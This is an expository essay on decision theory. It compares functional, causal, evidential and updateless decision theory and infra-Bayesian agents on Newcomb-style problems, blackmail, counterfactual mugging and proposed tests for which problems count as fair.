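Two such agents playing the prisoner's dilemma against each other can learn to cooperate. If each can either keep $1,000 or have $3,000 paid to the other, both can end up with about $3,000 a round. However, the theorem guarantees each of them only $1,000, and many outcomes in between are possible. All these results concern long-run averages, and the agent considers only the current round's reward. The results therefore don't rule out the agent choosing an act that earns a high reward now but ruins every later round.

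### Planning for the worst case

A learner's guarantee usually requires that one of its hypotheses be true. Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), explained why this is too much to ask of an agent that is part of its own environment. The agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, and none of them can contain a complete model of it. (Researchers at Google have taken the opposite approach in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which develops a theory of agents whose hypotheses do include the truth about the world they belong to.)

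Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave some questions open because it is a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the members of the set. The agent calculates the lowest expected utility each policy could have across the set and chooses the policy for which this is highest. Kosoy said in a later interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that the agent gets at least that much expected utility if the true environment is anywhere in the set.

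To handle Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent must assign infinite utility to any outcome that contradicts the forecast. It never receives this utility, which only keeps mistaken forecasts from determining the worst case. If the agent takes one box, the forecast "both" gives infinite utility and the forecast "one" gives $1,000,000, so the worst case is $1,000,000. If it takes both, the worst case is $1,000. It therefore takes one box.

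The agent handles counterfactual mugging in a similar way. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it adds the value of the other branch to its calculation as a constant instead of discarding it. It still compares policies as it did before the toss, so it pays, as a UDT agent does. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* applies a more general version of the theory to this problem, XOR Blackmail and several variants of Newcomb's problem.

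But the trick works only if a mistaken forecast has some chance of being exposed. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that Omega wrongly expects to refuse can expose the mistake by paying after tails, which happens half the time. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that would leave the $1,000 may still worry that the predictor expects it to take both. The large box would then be empty, and the agent could never show what it would have done with a full one. Its worst case is $1,000 under either policy, so it has no reason to prefer leaving the $1,000. If the predictor filled the box by mistake even rarely, the agent could expose the false forecast and would leave the $1,000. In the theory, influence that meets this condition is called "pseudocausal". No-mega's game also fails the condition, because it depends on a request that the agent never receives.

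The worst-case approach also allows a hypothesis to describe only some acts. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a class of models that recommend one act in each situation and set a minimum for the sum of its expected reward and a measure of how good the next situation is. They place no limits on what follows any other act. Such a model can be right about the ten without containing any claim about the five, which seems a promising response to Garrabrant's first obstacle.

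In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working learner of this kind. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and only one situation, so it doesn't have to plan ahead. They report that it chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and has lower worst-case regret than standard learners when some probabilities are unknown. If each hypothesis contains a single distribution and the agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner. Aryal and colleagues treat this as a check on their program, but it also means the agent makes the usual choices in ordinary problems when its beliefs are precise.

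With less precise beliefs, it can be overcautious. Suppose the walker knows only that the chance of rain is between 5% and 30%. Leaving the umbrella is worth between 7 and 9.5, and taking it is worth 8, so she takes it. A Bayesian who considered the two extremes equally likely would value leaving it at 8.25 and go without. If the true chance is 5%, the cautious walker gives up 1.5 units every morning until she learns enough to narrow the range.

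## Functional decision theory and its alleged failures in everyday cases

Unlike learning agents, FDT has no theorems that bound how much it can lose. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it mainly by comparing it with CDT and EDT on well-known problems. They claim it agrees with both rivals in simple settings and seems to do better than either on every "fair" problem.

They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the dilemma at hand. The outcome may depend on a forecast of her act but not on which theory she follows, as under the rule Yudkowsky had proposed for TDT. This account is informal, and they admit in a footnote that they can't yet define the class. If "fair" meant "extensional", the claim would probably be false, since Fallenstein showed how to build an extensional problem that defeats any theory of the kind she defined. Her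 proof doesn't apply directly to FDT, because nobody has defined FDT precisely enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim with a thought experiment about two contracts. The first binds a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast. The second binds the agent not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The agent signs the first because it makes her much more likely to get the million, and refuses the second because it wouldn't change whether she has the lesion. An FDT agent takes one box without a contract, and also smokes.

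### Blackmail, a twin and a father

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. He explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he thinks the theory gives "insane recommendations".

In Schwarz's blackmail case, someone threatens to reveal an indiscretion unless the agent pays $1, and exposure would ruin her. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and approaches only those people. The agent is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because if her decision function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably have left her alone.

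How accurately the blackmailer must predict people for refusing to be the better policy depends on the stakes. Suppose he demands $1 and misjudges a fraction e of people, and ruin is as bad as losing $100,000. An agent who would refuse loses e × $100,000 on average, and one who would pay loses (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is better only if e is below about one in 100,000. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, refusing costs $1,000 on average and paying costs 99 cents, so even an FDT agent pays. But if he demands $5,000, the FDT agent refuses whenever he is right more than about 95% of the time. A CDT agent pays in all these cases.

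Schwarz also objects to FDT's advice in a prisoner's dilemma with a clone. If both prisoners confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. FDT recommends silence because the clone's decision function will return the same answer. Schwarz thinks the agent should confess, since confessing shortens her sentence whatever the clone does. For the same reason, he thinks an agent who can see a million dollars in a transparent box should also take the $1,000 beside it.

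His fourth case, Procreation, involves no predictor or clone. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She also has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, a life with children is worth 40, never existing is worth 0, and there is a 70% chance that her father followed FDT. If FDT recommends having children, she gets 40. If it recommends not having them, there is a 70% chance that she was never born, which makes that recommendation worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. FDT therefore tells her to have children.

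A CDT agent with the same father takes her own existence for granted, stays childless and gets 100. An EDT agent does the same, because she already knows that she exists. The problem is therefore ordinary even in the narrow sense, but it doesn't meet the condition under which FDT agrees with CDT and EDT, because the father's choice came from the same decision function. The case has the structure of drnickbone's Problem 1, with the father in place of the simulated agent. A defender of FDT could call it unfair because the woman's existence depends on her father's act, not her own. The defender could also point out that few people's fathers followed FDT, and that with these values FDT's advice changes if the chance that the father did so is below 60%.

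### What counts as doing better

Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement about blackmail from neutral premises. He also accepts that FDT agents do better than CDT agents in one sense, because blackmailers who recognise them leave them alone. In another sense they do worse, since an agent who is already being blackmailed loses less by paying.

An engineer designing an agent to do well over its whole life might care more about how often blackmailers approach it. But Schwarz argues that even then the best design depends on the environment, because someone might punish agents for using FDT. He thinks a better design for a world like ours is a CDT agent who cares about other people and has some pride. If she would rather expose the blackmailer than submit, CDT tells her to refuse, and people who know this about her won't try to blackmail her.

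Concern for others has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent cares about the clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she does too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten whatever she does. Staying silent is therefore never worse than confessing, and it is better if the clone also stays silent.

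Many people care about others and about their own integrity, which may explain much everyday cooperation without FDT. This doesn't help someone who cares only about her own prison sentence, and Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But he doesn't think this makes the individual choices rational.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

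The best-known counterexample comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019). An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The bomb was put there by a long-dead predictor, who simulated the agent and would have left the box empty if she had predicted that the agent would take it. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted the agent would take the right box. Nobody will ever predict the agent's behaviour again.

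Under CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take the box with the bomb, because if her decision function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there.

MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. FDT satisfies the principle in ordinary problems. For example, an agent who follows FDT takes her umbrella if it is already raining.

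The error rate matters in the bomb case too. If the predictor errs with probability e, an agent who would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb loses (1 − e) × $100 on average, while one who would take the left-hand box dies with probability e. At an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, an FDT agent takes the bomb unless she values her life at more than about $10²⁶. That threshold falls to about $100 million at one in a million, and to $9,900 at one in a hundred. An FDT agent facing a predictor with human accuracy would therefore not burn herself to save $100.

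Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, replied that someone who takes the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Losing doesn't show that the bet was bad. He held that a decision problem should specify clearly how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across everything that could then happen. Across those outcomes, an agent who would take the left-hand box nearly always finds it empty and keeps her $100.

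MacAskill objected that judging acts by earlier beliefs gives bad advice about sandwiches. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado, then tasted both fillings and found that she prefers hummus. Her earlier beliefs favour the avocado sandwich, but she should choose hummus. Demski replied that her earlier beliefs favour the policy of choosing whichever she turns out to like. If she thought there was a 60% chance that she would prefer avocado, and her preferred sandwich is worth 10 and the other 6, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 8.4, while choosing whichever she turns out to like has an expected value of 10. This seems to answer the objection about sandwiches, but in the bomb case the best policy by the agent's earlier beliefs still requires the agent to burn, and Demski accepts this.

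Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, she takes the left-hand box. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even under UDT she should pay. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) closes this gap by specifying that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

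If the simulation also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that her choice doesn't affect her if she is simulated, but that taking the left-hand box will kill her if she is real, so she would pay to avoid that box. The commenter pointed out that UDT can't represent this attitude, because its utilities attach to whole histories of the world rather than to the person making the choice. People plausibly care about themselves in this way, so UDT may be a poor guide for them.

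### When a predictor counts as running the agent's algorithm

MacAskill's objection to how FDT classifies correlations is harder to dismiss than the bomb objection, because it affects which problems count as ordinary under the theory. A defender could accept FDT's advice about the bomb and say that nobody will ever face such a choice.

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice without running or modelling the agent's algorithm. She may know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or she may have painted the transparent box green because the agent finds that colour hard to resist. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such forecasts as merely correlated with the choice, as the lesion is with smoking, and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people work like this. He also thinks the case for taking one box never depended on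 how the predictor makes her forecast.

Suppose some physical process inclines people to take one box and also, by a separate route, puts a million dollars in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it would in the lesion case. Now suppose a person sees from the process that the agent will take one box, and puts the money in for that reason. Here FDT presumably recommends taking one box. In the cases between these two, the person only half understands what she is doing. FDT's advice has to change somewhere along the series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could determine whether the agent should leave $1,000 behind.

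The wide definition of an ordinary problem has the same difficulty. It excludes problems whose payoffs depend on a model of the agent, so if it is indeterminate whether a helper with only partial understanding has such a model, it is also indeterminate whether the problem is ordinary.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a post in defence of FDT, argues that people constantly reveal what rules they follow, and that employers hire only those they expect to work hard. It concludes that FDT has a practical advantage, because its followers can keep to a plan after they have received the benefit. One commenter replied that in Parfit's hitchhiker, a follower of FDT wouldn't pay a human driver, because the driver reads the hitchhiker's face and beliefs about what he will do, and doesn't run anything like his algorithm. Another suggested that one person might still model another well enough.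 The first answered that accuracy is irrelevant under FDT, and that all that matters is whether the driver is running the same algorithm. So supporters of FDT can't assume that it recommends keeping promises to people who judge us by our faces.

Demski sympathizes with the worry that FDT takes both boxes too often, but he doubts that an agent should take one box whenever a forecast beats chance. In the example of the Scots, he supposes that the agent takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots have read. If she had taken one box, those 10% might have too, but that may not be enough to change a forecast based on nationality.

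He also replies that sharp changes in advice are not unusual, because under any theory that maximises expected utility, a tiny change in an act's value can alter which act is best. In such cases, though, the two acts are almost equally good just before and after the advice changes. In MacAskill's series, the estimated gain from taking one box under FDT seems to jump from −$1,000 to $999,000.

Uncertainty about whether the process counts as the agent's algorithm could smooth out the jump. If she gives probability q to its counting, she takes one box when q is above one in a thousand, the same threshold as in drnickbone's Problem 1. At exactly that value, the two acts are equally good. But this requires a fact about whether the process counts, and MacAskill doubts that there is one.

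MacAskill's example is a pair of calculators. The second gives the same answers as the first, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means what it usually means, the second calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If people in the country where it was made use the sign the other way round, it runs the same algorithm as the first. MacAskill argues that nothing in the two machines determines which description is correct.

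If MacAskill is right about computation, FDT may not be safe even in the umbrella problem. Its agreement with CDT there assumes that nothing in the clouds computes what the walker will decide. MacAskill points out that, on most accounts of physical computation, very many processes carry out very many computations at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and she would then have to suppose that it changed along with her choice. The same could be true of the weather. FDT needs a principled reason to ignore such a match, which most people would regard as irrelevant.

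A reply in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) proposes a practical test, under which two processes run the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps in working out the other's. The calculators pass because anyone can reverse a sign. A program and its translation into a language that swaps capital and small letters pass for the same reason. The test handles differences of notation, but its implications are less clear for a driver who knows the hitchhiker only from ten minutes' conversation.

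*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) instead argues that the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends, by stipulation, on the agent's decision procedure, and that taking one box follows from this. That may be a fair defence of FDT's answer to the puzzle, but in everyday life nobody can stipulate how other people form their expectations.

Even FDT's supporters regard this as unfinished work. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper that argues for the theory, notes that a full specification will need a theory of algorithmic similarity and of what would follow if an algorithm's output were different. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) grants that FDT is underdefined and proposes a version meant to avoid the difficulty. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can define FDT adequately,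 because the problem of working out what depends on the agent's function is ill-posed. Demski thinks CDT will eventually face a similar problem, because physics is mathematical and supposing a different act therefore also means supposing different mathematics. He doesn't expect causal decision theorists to agree.

FDT can also leave a choice open even when everyone knows who is running which algorithm. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can't communicate, each with a different serial number. Any agent can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing. CDT and EDT agents never volunteer, so they all get nothing. A version of FDT that chooses policies recommends having exactly one volunteer, which is worth about $999,000 to an agent who doesn't yet know her number.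 But "number 1 volunteers" and "number 2 volunteers" are equally good policies, and the theory as published doesn't specify how to choose between them.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Critics have also built problems in which FDT's good answer to Newcomb's problem costs its followers money elsewhere. Schwarz describes one, called Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). The boxes and the choice are the same, but the predictor has worked out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and has left it empty if the agent would take only one.

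Every theory recommends taking both boxes in the Revenge, since the forecast is about what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent would take one box there, so it finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000, while a CDT agent, which would take both, gets $1,001,000.

The Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's account because the outcome doesn't depend only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz sees no good reason for this verdict. He considers the Revenge analogous to Newcomb's problem, since Newcomb's predictor favours people disposed to take one box and the Revenge's predictor favours people disposed to take both. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who wrote *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, uses a similar case to argue that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way.

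*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that the Revenge works only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent. If the agent knows about the whole arrangement, including the simulations she might be in, she can choose one answer for the Revenge and another for the simulated Newcomb's problem. Taking one box in both problems yields nothing. Taking two boxes in the Revenge and one in the simulation yields $1,000, and taking two in both problems yields $1,001,000. An FDT agent therefore takes two boxes each time and does as well as the CDT agent. She does worse only if the simulated agent believes that she faces an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

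A commenter objected that a simulated agent who knows she is simulated is no use for predicting what the real agent would do in Newcomb's problem. The defender of FDT answered that the simulated agent doesn't know she is simulated, only how likely it is.

This changes even FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. The defender showed this with a small version that has $1 in the transparent box and either $1,000 or nothing in the other. A "Bloody Revenge" pays $1 billion to agents who would take both boxes in the small version. An agent who thinks she is in the small version gains $999 by taking one box if she is right, but misses out on $1 billion if she is in a simulation for the Bloody Revenge. If she cares equally about both outcomes, she takes both boxes whenever she gives the simulation a probability above about one in a million. The defender concluded that one can't say what FDT recommends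 in a problem without specifying which other problems the agent might be in.

### Adding up the scores

Allowing the predictor to deceive doesn't favour CDT in general, because one can reverse the Revenge. In Newcomb's Apology, the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and the agent then chooses between one box and both. Everyone takes both, but the FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000. Openly unfair problems can also favour either theory, since one predictor can give a million dollars to everyone who follows CDT and another can do the same for FDT.

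| Problem | FDT | CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Prize for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Prize for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes giving each problem a weight and comparing the weighted totals. If the Revenge and the Apology have equal weights, they cancel, and so do the two prizes. That leaves Newcomb's problem, where FDT does better than CDT. If Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology each have a weight of one third, FDT averages about $667,300 and CDT about $334,300.

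With unequal weights, CDT can win. Suppose the Revenge has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each. FDT then averages 0.2 × $1,000,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $400,800, and CDT averages $601,000. Leaving out the prizes, FDT comes out ahead only if

w(Revenge) − w(Apology) < 0.999 × w(Newcomb),

where w is the weight of each problem.

Symmetry alone doesn't determine which problems to pair, or whether a problem's mirror image is as common as the problem. The argument for giving the Revenge and the Apology equal weights is that they are mirror images, but Schwarz pairs the Revenge with Newcomb's problem. If those two are the only problems and have equal weights, FDT averages $500,500 and CDT $501,000.

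These totals also assume that the FDT agent keeps taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If she knew that the Revenge was common enough to make this a losing policy, she would take both boxes there too and do as well as a CDT agent. CDT's advantage depends on her being wrong about which problems she is likely to meet, and Yudkowsky and Soares rule out such errors by requiring accurate beliefs.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that in everyday life the weights favour FDT, because people often judge others' character when deciding whether to trust them and rarely try to punish trustworthiness. This is plausible. A shopkeeper who gives a customer credit because the customer would return a lost wallet is offering something like the Apology. There are exceptions, such as a smuggler who hires only people who would keep the wallet, and so offers something like the Revenge. Another reply questioned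 how often real choices have these payoffs, since people also care about their reputation and about doing the right thing.

Even the weight of Newcomb's problem is open to dispute. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that a reasonable definition of "fair" can exclude it. On this definition, a problem is unfair if people are punished in it for picking the option that is causally most useful in their situation, and Newcomb's predictor punishes people for taking both boxes. An FDT supporter would reply that taking both boxes isn't the most useful option if it goes with an empty box, which is the original disagreement again. But anyone who accepts the commenter's definition has to give Newcomb's problem a weight of zero. If the mirror images still cancel, FDT and CDT then get the same score.

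## Proposed tests for telling pathological problems from normal ones

FDT's supporters and critics rate it differently because they disagree about which problems should count. They can't settle this by counting every problem, because every procedure does worse than some rival on some problem. Fallenstein's evil problems show this for the theories she defined. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) shows how to construct such a problem, without formal logic, for any theory that always permits at least one act.

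### Boxes filled by a theory's own advice

XDT stands for any such theory. An agent may take one of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

- If XDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque one holds $2,000. XDT's followers get $1,000, and agents who do the opposite get $2,000.
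- If XDT permits only the opaque box, that box is empty. XDT's followers get nothing, and agents who do the opposite get $1,000.
- If XDT permits either, the opaque box is again empty. A follower who tosses a coin averages $500, and someone who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

In the last case, a follower of XDT might happen to take the transparent box every time, and then nobody would beat her. But XDT doesn't require her to do so. A refined theory that did require it would face a problem of its own, in which the opaque box is filled according to the refined theory's advice.

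The usual complaints about predictors don't apply to Skalse's boxes. Whoever fills them only has to work out what XDT permits, which must be possible if anyone is to use XDT. They don't need to know which theory the agent follows or predict what she will do. The boxes also give everyone the same options, so they avoid the causal decision theorist James Joyce's objection that Newcomb's predictor gives one-boxers better options than two-boxers.

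An FDT agent facing the boxes built for FDT takes the transparent one and gets $1,000, because the opaque box would be empty if her decision function returned "opaque". Since it doesn't, the opaque box contains $2,000, which an agent who reasons differently can take.

### Whether two agents face the same problem

Skalse considers the defense that XDT's followers and their rivals don't face the same problem. Two situations could count as the same in three senses. They are physically equivalent if the same acts lead to the same outcomes, with the same utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing, and epistemically equivalent if the agents give every proposition the same probability.

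XDT's follower and her rival face the same boxes and see the same things. But if they know which theories they follow, taking the opaque box would give the follower, but not the rival, evidence that XDT permits taking it and therefore that it is empty. If two agents face the same problem only when their epistemic situations are equivalent, then nobody has beaten XDT at the same problem.

That reply also affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent each know their own theory well enough to predict what they will do. The EDT agent infers that the million is in the box, and the CDT agent infers that it isn't. Because their beliefs differ, they face different problems, so the EDT agent's extra money no longer counts against CDT. Supporters of TDT and FDT can't use this argument against CDT either. Skalse notes that the comparison still holds if the agents can't predict their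 own acts, and grants that some people will dislike this result.

Taken literally, the requirement rules out even the umbrella problem. The walker who maximises expected utility is sure she will take the umbrella, and the alphabetical chooser is sure she will leave it, so they disagree about at least one proposition.

A looser test would require the agents to give each state the same probability conditional on each act. Both walkers put the chance of rain at 30% whatever they do, so they face the same problem. In Newcomb's problem, both agents put the chance of the million at 99% given one box and 1% given both, so the EDT agent's winnings count again. At Skalse's boxes the agents still disagree, so XDT's loss doesn't count. The test seems to separate the problems roughly as FDT's supporters want, but this depends on the agents knowing which theory they follow. If neither does, taking the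 opaque box gives both the same evidence, so they face the same problem, and XDT's follower still gets less.

Another reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other box. But the rival who takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either, so the right act in identical circumstances would depend on which theory the agent follows. Skalse suspects that this restates the claim about different problems.

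### An agent who can't act on her own advice

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) reaches a similar result without comparing rivals. It divides an agent, Alice, into Emma, who forms beliefs by the laws of probability, and Dan, who chooses. An act is counterfactually optimal if Emma expects at least as much reward given that act as given any other, which is the standard EDT uses. Emma assigns a probability above zero to every act Dan might choose, because she couldn't evaluate an act with zero probability.

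Dan must pick one of ten boxes. Omega has all of Emma's data and knows her starting beliefs, so it can calculate how likely she thinks Dan is to pick each box. It puts a reward in the lowest-numbered box that she thinks he has at most a 10% chance of picking. There must be such a box, because the ten probabilities add up to 100%. Emma can do the same calculation, so she knows where the reward is and is at least 90% sure that Dan will miss it.

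Emma can't solve this by telling Dan which box to choose. If she expected him to listen, she would think him very likely to choose that box, and Omega would have put the reward in another. In drnickbone's similar ten-box problem, the money went where a simulated TDT agent was least likely to look. Here it goes where Emma least expects Dan to look, so Dan's decision procedure makes no difference. Hoang concludes that counterfactual optimisation is a property of algorithms, not an algorithm itself. An algorithm can have this property on many problems, but none has it on every problem.

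The theorem does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, because AIXI's framework assumes that the reward for an act never depends on how likely the agent thought she was to take it. That condition could serve as a test for ordinary problems. The umbrella problem passes, because a walker without an umbrella gets just as wet whether or not she expected to leave it behind. Hoang thinks the condition is unrealistic for an agent who is part of the world, since others can study her and exploit what they learn.

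### What no-free-lunch theorems show

Hoang compares this result with the no-free-lunch theorems in the theory of learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996. These theorems concern average performance. Suppose the walker notes whether each of three days was wet or dry, then predicts the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records. If all 16 are equally likely, wet and dry days follow each three-day record equally often, so every rule for predicting the fourth day, including "the same as yesterday" and "the opposite of yesterday", is right half the time.

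The two rules can still perform differently in an actual climate. If 80% of days resemble the day before, the first is right 80% of the time and the second 20%. They tie in the theorem only because it gives every possible record equal weight, and anyone who expects the past to be any guide to the future would give some records more weight than others.

Skalse and Hoang instead prove that each procedure does badly on at least one problem. This doesn't imply that all procedures do equally well on average. XDT could lose $1,000 on Skalse's box problem and still outperform other procedures on nearly every other problem. But a designer can't use either kind of theorem to decide which problems to give up. Hoang suggests imitating the defence of Bayesian probability. Its supporters can't prove that it learns best in every possible world, so they prove that only Bayesians have certain desirable properties,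 such as never accepting a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose.

A designer who calls a problem unfair in effect accepts that the agent may do badly on it. In *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, jaek (2019) doubts that a problem is ever fair if someone else in it has the agent's source code or a copy of the agent. jaek still favours one-boxing if the predictor relies on the agent's past behaviour and the agent expects to meet many more such predictors, but the reason is reputation, and CDT also supports one-boxing for that reason. One commenter said that designers who call a problem unfair are spending limited "no free lunch points", accepting poor results in worlds that don't exist to get better ones in worlds that do. The commenter also warned against being too sure which worlds exist. An agent built on the assumption that nobody can read minds could lose to a real mind reader again and again,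 while one that kept a small doubt would lose only a limited number of times.

### Payoffs that depend only on acts

Yudkowsky's rule for TDT and Fallenstein's provable extensionality both call a problem fair if the agent's payoff depends only on what she does. This test correctly excludes a prize for following CDT. However, it admits Skalse's boxes, where the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, and it excludes a problem that looks much more like everyday life.

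That problem is Agent Simulates Predictor. Gary Drescher proposed it in April 2010, distilling it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. The forum post *Example decision theory problem* introduced it to more readers the next year. The problem uses the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power instead of a detailed simulation. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

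The agent simulates the predictor and learns its forecast before deciding what to do. She therefore treats the forecast as settled and takes both boxes, since that is then worth $1,000 more. The predictor can't follow every step of her reasoning, but it can foresee the conclusion, so it leaves the large box empty and she gets only $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor would reason only that the forecast will match her choice, so she would take one box and get the million.

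*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two kinds of proof search. One covers every proof in PA, while the other covers only proofs up to some large length but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA proves only truths. The agent looks for the highest payoff first, as modal UDT does, and the predictor fills the large box only if she finds a proof that the agent takes one box.

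Suppose the agent has the limited search in ZFC and the predictor has the unlimited search in PA. The agent's search must end, so PA can trace it step by step and prove what the agent does. ZFC has a short proof that PA can do this. The agent therefore finds a proof that the large box is full if and only if it takes one box. It then takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

If the agent and the predictor swap searches, the predictor's search is the one that must end, so the agent can trace it in PA and find out what is in the large box. PA then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the large box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty, and the agent takes both either way. ZFC also has a short proof that the agent takes both, so the predictor finds it and leaves the large box empty. One commenter points out that this agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's are consistent, so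 it may be right to take both. Even so, the agent with the unlimited search ends up with $999,000 less than the agent with the limited one.

With the searches swapped, a program that simply takes one box finds the large box full, but a program that does so after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow finds it empty. The payoffs don't depend on acts alone, so the problem doesn't count as fair. Yet the farmer with the honesty box is in the predictor's position whenever a customer is cleverer than she is, and most people have to judge somebody whose reasoning they can't fully follow.

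The discussion in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* doesn't settle the question in its title. One participant had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, using game trees, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic, but Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them. Another suggested that a long series of rounds is fair even if a single round isn't. If the predictor is a logical inductor that learns from earlier rounds, it eventually predicts accurately what any agent who keeps to one policy will do, whatever her code, so only the policy matters.

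Someone else proposed that a problem is fair if it captures something real, and traced the following game to bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. A person who has heard that UDT is an excellent predictor writes 9, expecting it to foresee this. The UDT agent does, and writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing. It gets $1 and the person gets $9, even though it is the better predictor. Stubborn people win real negotiations in much the same way, so excluding such problems would exclude many ordinary situations.

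### When information seems to do harm

*Ordinary and unordinary decision theory* proposes a test based on Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages. For decisions, it implies that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who then picks the best act:

E[max E(U(a) | X)] ≥ max E(U(a)).

X is the information, U(a) is the utility of act a, E is the expected value, and "max" takes the highest value among the available acts. The left side is the utility an agent expects if she learns X before choosing, and the right side is the most she can expect without learning it. If a problem seems to violate the inequality, the theorem still holds, and the problem must be something other than a choice among acts with given payoffs. The post calls such problems "unordinary".

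The walker with a forecast passes, because she expects 8.6 if she sees the forecast before choosing and 8 if she doesn't. Counterfactual mugging fails. An agent who fixes her policy before the toss can expect $4,950. If she instead learns how the coin landed and then does what is best, she refuses to pay after tails. Omega foresees this and pays nothing after heads, so she expects $0, and learning the result seems to cost her $4,950. The post treats the problem as a game between the agent and her counterfactual self. Because neither gains by paying for the other, the post argues that her refusal is not irrational, just as it accepts defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

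Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes fails too. The post argues that a perfect predictor can't leave a visible million for someone who is free to take both boxes, so anyone who looks first gets only $1,000. Someone who chooses without looking could get $1,000,000, so it should be worth paying up to $999,000 to avoid seeing the contents.

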